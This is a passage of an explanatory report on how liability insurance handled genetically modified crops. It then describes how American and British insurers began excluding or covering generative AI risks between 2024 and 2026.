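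Without admitting wrongdoing, StarLink's licensing company and the seed firm Advanta later agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink (SeedQuest's *Settlement proposed in non-StarLink corn farmer class action litigations*). About 8,000 farmers in Nebraska received up to $11 million more, bringing the total to $121 million, according to Third World Network's *Farmers US$11 Million StarLink Settlement* (2004).

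LibertyLink rice 601 cost far more. Bayer and its partners had tested this weedkiller-tolerant rice in American fields from 1998 to 2001 but never sold it. In August 2006 the US agriculture department announced that traces had appeared in commercial long-grain rice. Horster estimates that about 30% of that year's American rice harvest was contaminated. Investigators never established how the rice had got into the commercial supply.

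About 12,200 plaintiffs sued. According to Bayer's annual report for 2011, the company lost all six jury trials in 2009 and 2010, and a seventh, against the rice mill Riceland, in March 2011. That July, Bayer agreed to pay growers up to $750 million if farmers with at least 85% of the country's long-grain rice area joined the settlement. Farmers with more than 90% of the area joined. Bayer also settled with importers, mills and others for about $133 million, bringing the total to as much as $883 million. Deutsche Welle (2011) reported that Bayer still denied negligence.

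To get the basic payment, growers only had to produce a government form listing the acres they had planted, according to farmdoc daily (2011), a University of Illinois service. They did not have to show that their own rice was contaminated. This made sense because prices had fallen across the whole market, even for clean rice. The losses were correlated and reached farms nowhere near a GM field, and precautions on those farms could not have prevented them.

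Bayer could afford the $883 million bill, which at the exchange rate of the time was about an eighth of the cash its operations generated in 2011. It is less clear whether its insurers helped pay. Bayer reported that it had product liability insurance for lawsuits over three groups of drugs, but for the rice lawsuits it mentioned only the money it had set aside. That suggests it had little or no insurance for them, though the company may simply not have mentioned any.

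These figures are more reliable than the estimates of total economic cost. Horster gives $2 billion to $2.7 billion for StarLink and $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for the rice. Both estimates come from Germany's organic food federation, which opposes GM crops. Horster also says a group of producers received $136.8 million in compensation. This matches the jury's award in the Riceland case, but a judge had cut that award sharply and the case was still open in early 2012.

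### Cover in Germany since 2016

Horster concluded from such cases that courts had dealt with missing approvals, labelling rules and patents. As far as Horster knew, nobody had established or paid for actual damage to health or the environment. The StarLink settlements are a partial exception, because companies paid over alleged harm to health that had not been proven. In 2002 an American judge approved $9 million for consumers who said the maize had given them allergic reactions, although government tests on 17 of them had found no sign of an allergy to it.

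In 2003 British underwriters had explained their refusal by comparing GM crops to asbestos and thalidomide, but no harm of that kind had appeared by 2016. The actual losses depended on what regulators permitted and buyers accepted, and a longer record of safe harvests does not remove that risk. Horster thought the risk was high in itself, because the rules could change and the mere presence of unauthorised GM material could lead to a claim.

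Horster noted that German property insurance could still pay if protesters destroyed a GM crop, as they did with part of a field of GM potatoes at Zepkow in 2010. BIB had refused to cover that risk in Britain.

The most recent statement of the German industry's position is *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025), a letter of 25 April 2025 from the insurers' association, GDV, to the justice ministry. GDV wrote that exclusions for genetic engineering had become established across much of the business liability market and that only a few insurers offered cover. A company that needed cover could still ask for it, and after assessing the individual risk, an insurer might waive all or part of the exclusion or sell a separate genetic engineering policy. GDV said it knew of no shortage of cover and no problems with uninsured losses.

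The letter was about laboratories and production plants, where an insurer can inspect the precautions and there is no neighbour's harvest to contaminate, so it is weak evidence that a farmer could negotiate the same thing for a field. The association was also arguing against compulsory insurance. German law has long provided for some operators to be required to carry cover for injury and property damage, but the government has never issued the regulation needed to bring this requirement into force. The association warned that issuing it would make cover more expensive and perhaps scarcer, and that some facilities might have to close because nobody would insure them.

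German growers have had no GM maize to insure since the 2009 suspension. It is unclear whether British farm policies still contain endorsement 030A or something like it.

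## How insurers are excluding AI risks, 2024 to 2026

Most American insurers base their business liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from coverage starting in January 2026.

Some insurers had already written their own exclusions. Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion lists ChatGPT and Bard among its examples, according to *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* on Policyholder Pulse, a law-firm blog for policyholders. Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so Hamilton probably wrote the clause around then or earlier.

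### Verisk's three forms

The basic liability policy of an American business, called commercial general liability, has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a briefing from the trade association for independent insurance agents, describes the three forms, all of them optional:

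- CG 40 47 excludes claims arising out of generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 excludes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 goes with a separate coverage part for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. This definition covers any chatbot or image generator. It probably doesn't cover a model that only scores loan applications, though an insurer could argue that a score is a "response". The definition applies whether the business built the tool or bought it, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

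Suppose a chatbot on a furniture shop's website wrongly tells a customer that a rival shop is facing a fraud investigation, and the rival sues for $400,000. (Google faces a similar claim, for $110 million, because its AI search summary stated that a state attorney general was suing a solar company.) Coverage B would normally pay for the furniture shop's lawyers and any damages. If the policy includes CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the insurer can refuse to pay. CG 35 08 would not affect the claim, because it does not deal with defamation. If the chatbot had instead recommended a mixture of cleaning products that injured a customer, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim but CG 40 48 would not.

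The shop's case is easy because the chatbot wrote the offending words. In other cases the dispute will be over the phrase "arising out of". NFU Mutual's endorsement 030A required a link to the crop's genetic characteristics, but Verisk's wording does not require that the AI did anything wrong. A builder who uses AI for only one estimate could still face the exclusion if that estimate contributes to a later claim, as Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage pointed out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

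Policyholder Pulse thinks courts may not go that far, and gives several reasons:

- Courts read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. If the rival also alleged that a salesman repeated the accusation by phone, the furniture shop's insurer might have to defend the shop against both allegations.
- Courts have refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover that the customer paid for. Once a business uses AI in nearly everything it does, a broad reading of "arising out of" would leave it with hardly any insurance.
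- Many older policies still cover harm that happened while they were in force. If the chatbot gave its answer in 2025, the shop could claim on that year's policy, and argue that the insurer would not have needed a new exclusion in 2026 if the old wording had already ruled out AI claims.

These are arguments from lawyers who act for policyholders, and courts have yet to settle how the new forms apply.

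### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for three kinds of specialist policy, which cover claims against company directors (D&O), claims over professional mistakes (E&O), and claims against people who manage employee benefit plans (fiduciary liability). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full text, which excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity".

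Berkley's definition closely follows the OECD's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would include a spam filter, as well as the loan-scoring model that Verisk's definition probably leaves out.

If the furniture shop had a professional policy that would otherwise pay for the defamation, Berkley's exclusion would prevent the payment, because it applies to content generated with AI. If the scandal then hurt the company's share price and shareholders sued the directors for having called the chatbot thoroughly tested, that claim would be excluded too, because the exclusion extends to a company's statements about AI. Another clause excludes claims over promises made by chatbots. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and a policy with this exclusion would not pay a business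 in the same position.

Berkley's clause can affect even a company that uses no AI. It excludes claims over a company's failure to detect AI content made by somebody else or to train its staff adequately about AI. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when fraudsters used a digital clone of an executive in a video call. If investors sued a company's directors for falling for such a trick, Berkley could refuse to pay.

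### Filing, approval and use

An insurer in the regulated American market has to file a new wording with each state. The state may approve it, reject it or, in some cases, let the insurer use it unless the regulator objects. The insurer then decides which policies to attach it to. Much of the reporting on AI exclusions confuses these steps.

The best count of filings comes from Trades Coverage. According to Rosanes, it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, so insurers could use them. The records in force average fewer than 50 per state, and one insurer can create several by filing for different kinds of policy. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same 2,369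 records, but they are not a count of policies. Trades Coverage also sells insurance, so it has an interest in publicising gaps in cover.

Insuraviews, a company that sells data on insurance filings, found that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings in the first months of 2026. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that about 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a basic policy's limit is reached.

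Estimates of the approval rate differ. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that states had approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews put approvals at just over 41% and refusals at under 1%. Its approval figure is probably lower because it counts filings that were still pending or needed no formal approval. In the few cases where regulators refused, they objected to overly broad language, missing definitions, clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

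No reliable count exists of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers or never use. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately but wanted the option if claims grew, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, citing a Financial Times report. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, said in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers were still weighing their options. How widely they use the forms may not become clear until more policies come up for renewal.

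Companies with a commercial interest have given bolder estimates of adoption. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) cites unidentified "industry estimates" that a large majority of new commercial forms contain the wording. LaPorte is marketing chief at a security software company.

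But in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a review of insurers' filings which concluded that most insurers neither exclude AI nor expressly cover it. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, explains that they identified insurers that had filed exclusions and treated the rest as silent. They had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's forms. Their method also misses exclusions in the "surplus lines" market for unusual risks, where insurers do not have to file their policy wording. Their review is still better evidence than a prediction from a company that sells the replacement cover.

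### Why insurers want the option

Insurers' first complaint is that they cannot see how the models work. Mosaic Insurance, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, called large language models "a black box" and declined to insure risks from models like ChatGPT.

Insurers also have little loss history to price from, and most of it concerns other people's risks. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI that RAND examined, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 60% were about alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by the companies that build the models. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that ordinary businesses that use AI barely appear in these figures. That may mean their risk is low, or only that claims against them have not yet reached court. RAND warned that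 the incident records were incomplete, and claims that businesses settle privately would not appear in them.

The third worry is correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million if one company's AI agent went wrong, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. On a smaller scale, a badly adjusted vision system on a production line could pass a whole run of defective goods, so that one fault led to thousands of identical claims, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?*.

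RAND added a risk that does not require a technical failure. A court could rule that a common use of AI was illegal, and many companies that had followed the practice for years would become liable at the same time.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears of AI liability being uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that several existing kinds of policy already cover it without mentioning AI, and they expect specialist AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did.

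People debating AI exclusions usually cite cyber as the precedent. They do not appear to draw a comparison with GM crops, though somebody may have done so elsewhere. Buyers are in a different position now than they were with cyber. When ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but RAND found that nobody had yet filed a standalone AI policy in the regulated market.

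### What businesses can buy instead

Outside that market, several companies sell affirmative cover. Munich Re insures both developers and users of AI against poor performance, false output, bias and several other risks. The start-ups Armilla and AIUC offer standalone policies. AXA XL and Coalition added narrower AI endorsements to their policies in 2024. Coalition's endorsement covers security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes, so it would not cover the chatbot's defamatory answer.

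Testudo's planned policy would help because it covers defamation as well as injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data. But Testudo said it would not yet insure companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, or vendors that adapt existing models into new products. The Information reported that standalone policies had limits of $2 million to $50 million. Any of those limits would be plenty for the furniture shop, but even the highest is less than half of what the solar company is demanding from Google.

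Some British insurers have gone further than American insurers by stating in their main commercial policies that AI is covered, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Chubb's British guide for insurance buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, advises treating AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils". For example, a chatbot leaking personal data is still a privacy incident, so a cyber policy may pay. In the United States, though, Chubb is among the insurers that have filed AI exclusions.

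New policies can also cover less than they appear to. QBE agreed to pay fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, so a €10 million policy would pay at most €250,000 for those fines. Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded any event that could affect many customers at once. A business that depends on the same model as thousands of others would therefore still be uninsured against a failure that affected many of them at once, which is the kind insurers worry about most.

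A large company can set up its own insurer, called a captive, to cover risks that other insurers exclude. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, describes captives that pay when an exclusion blocks a claim on an ordinary policy. The money still comes from the company unless the captive buys reinsurance.

Some AI vendors also offer their customers indemnities. In autumn 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each announced that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft required customers to keep its built-in filters on. None of the announcements promised to pay for defamation, injury or bad advice, so these indemnities would not help the furniture shop. If one model led to many claims at once, thousands of customers would be relying on the same vendor to pay.

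Selling the new policies may be difficult while claims are rare. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, expects that businesses may not budget for AI cover until there are real losses (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

### Who has to pay for harm from AI

An exclusion costs a business money only if somebody can hold the business liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make that easier for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

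The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products cause physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of data not used for work. Victims normally have to prove the defect and the causal link. But the court must presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

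The directive does not cover defamation or purely financial loss, so it would not help the furniture shop's rival. But a customer injured by the chatbot's advice might have a claim against its developer. The added liability therefore falls mainly on companies that build or alter AI systems, the same companies that Testudo declined to insure.

States make most American liability law, and Congress has not passed a general law on harm from AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main federal proposals on the most advanced models, none of which has become law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then have a greater need for liability insurance, and insurers would have another reason to be careful about selling it.

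### Whether the exclusions have slowed AI use

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that insurers' withdrawal slows AI and that government should help build a market for cover. The argument is plausible, especially for small suppliers whose customers require proof of insurance before signing a contract. But nobody appears to have measured any such slowdown, or documented a company that dropped an AI project because it could not insure it.

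AI use has continued to rise since the exclusions became available. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Nearly all the exclusions that Trades Coverage counted were for kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. In a 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, 38% of respondents said AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% a year earlier. They most commonly used AI to estimate costs, as the builder does in Levin's example of how a builder might lose cover.

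These figures cannot show how much faster AI use would have grown with better insurance. Most insurers had not excluded AI by September 2026, and some businesses with an exclusion may not have noticed it. A fair test would compare companies whose policies gained an exclusion at renewal with similar companies whose policies did not. That requires a count of actual policies, which nobody has yet published.
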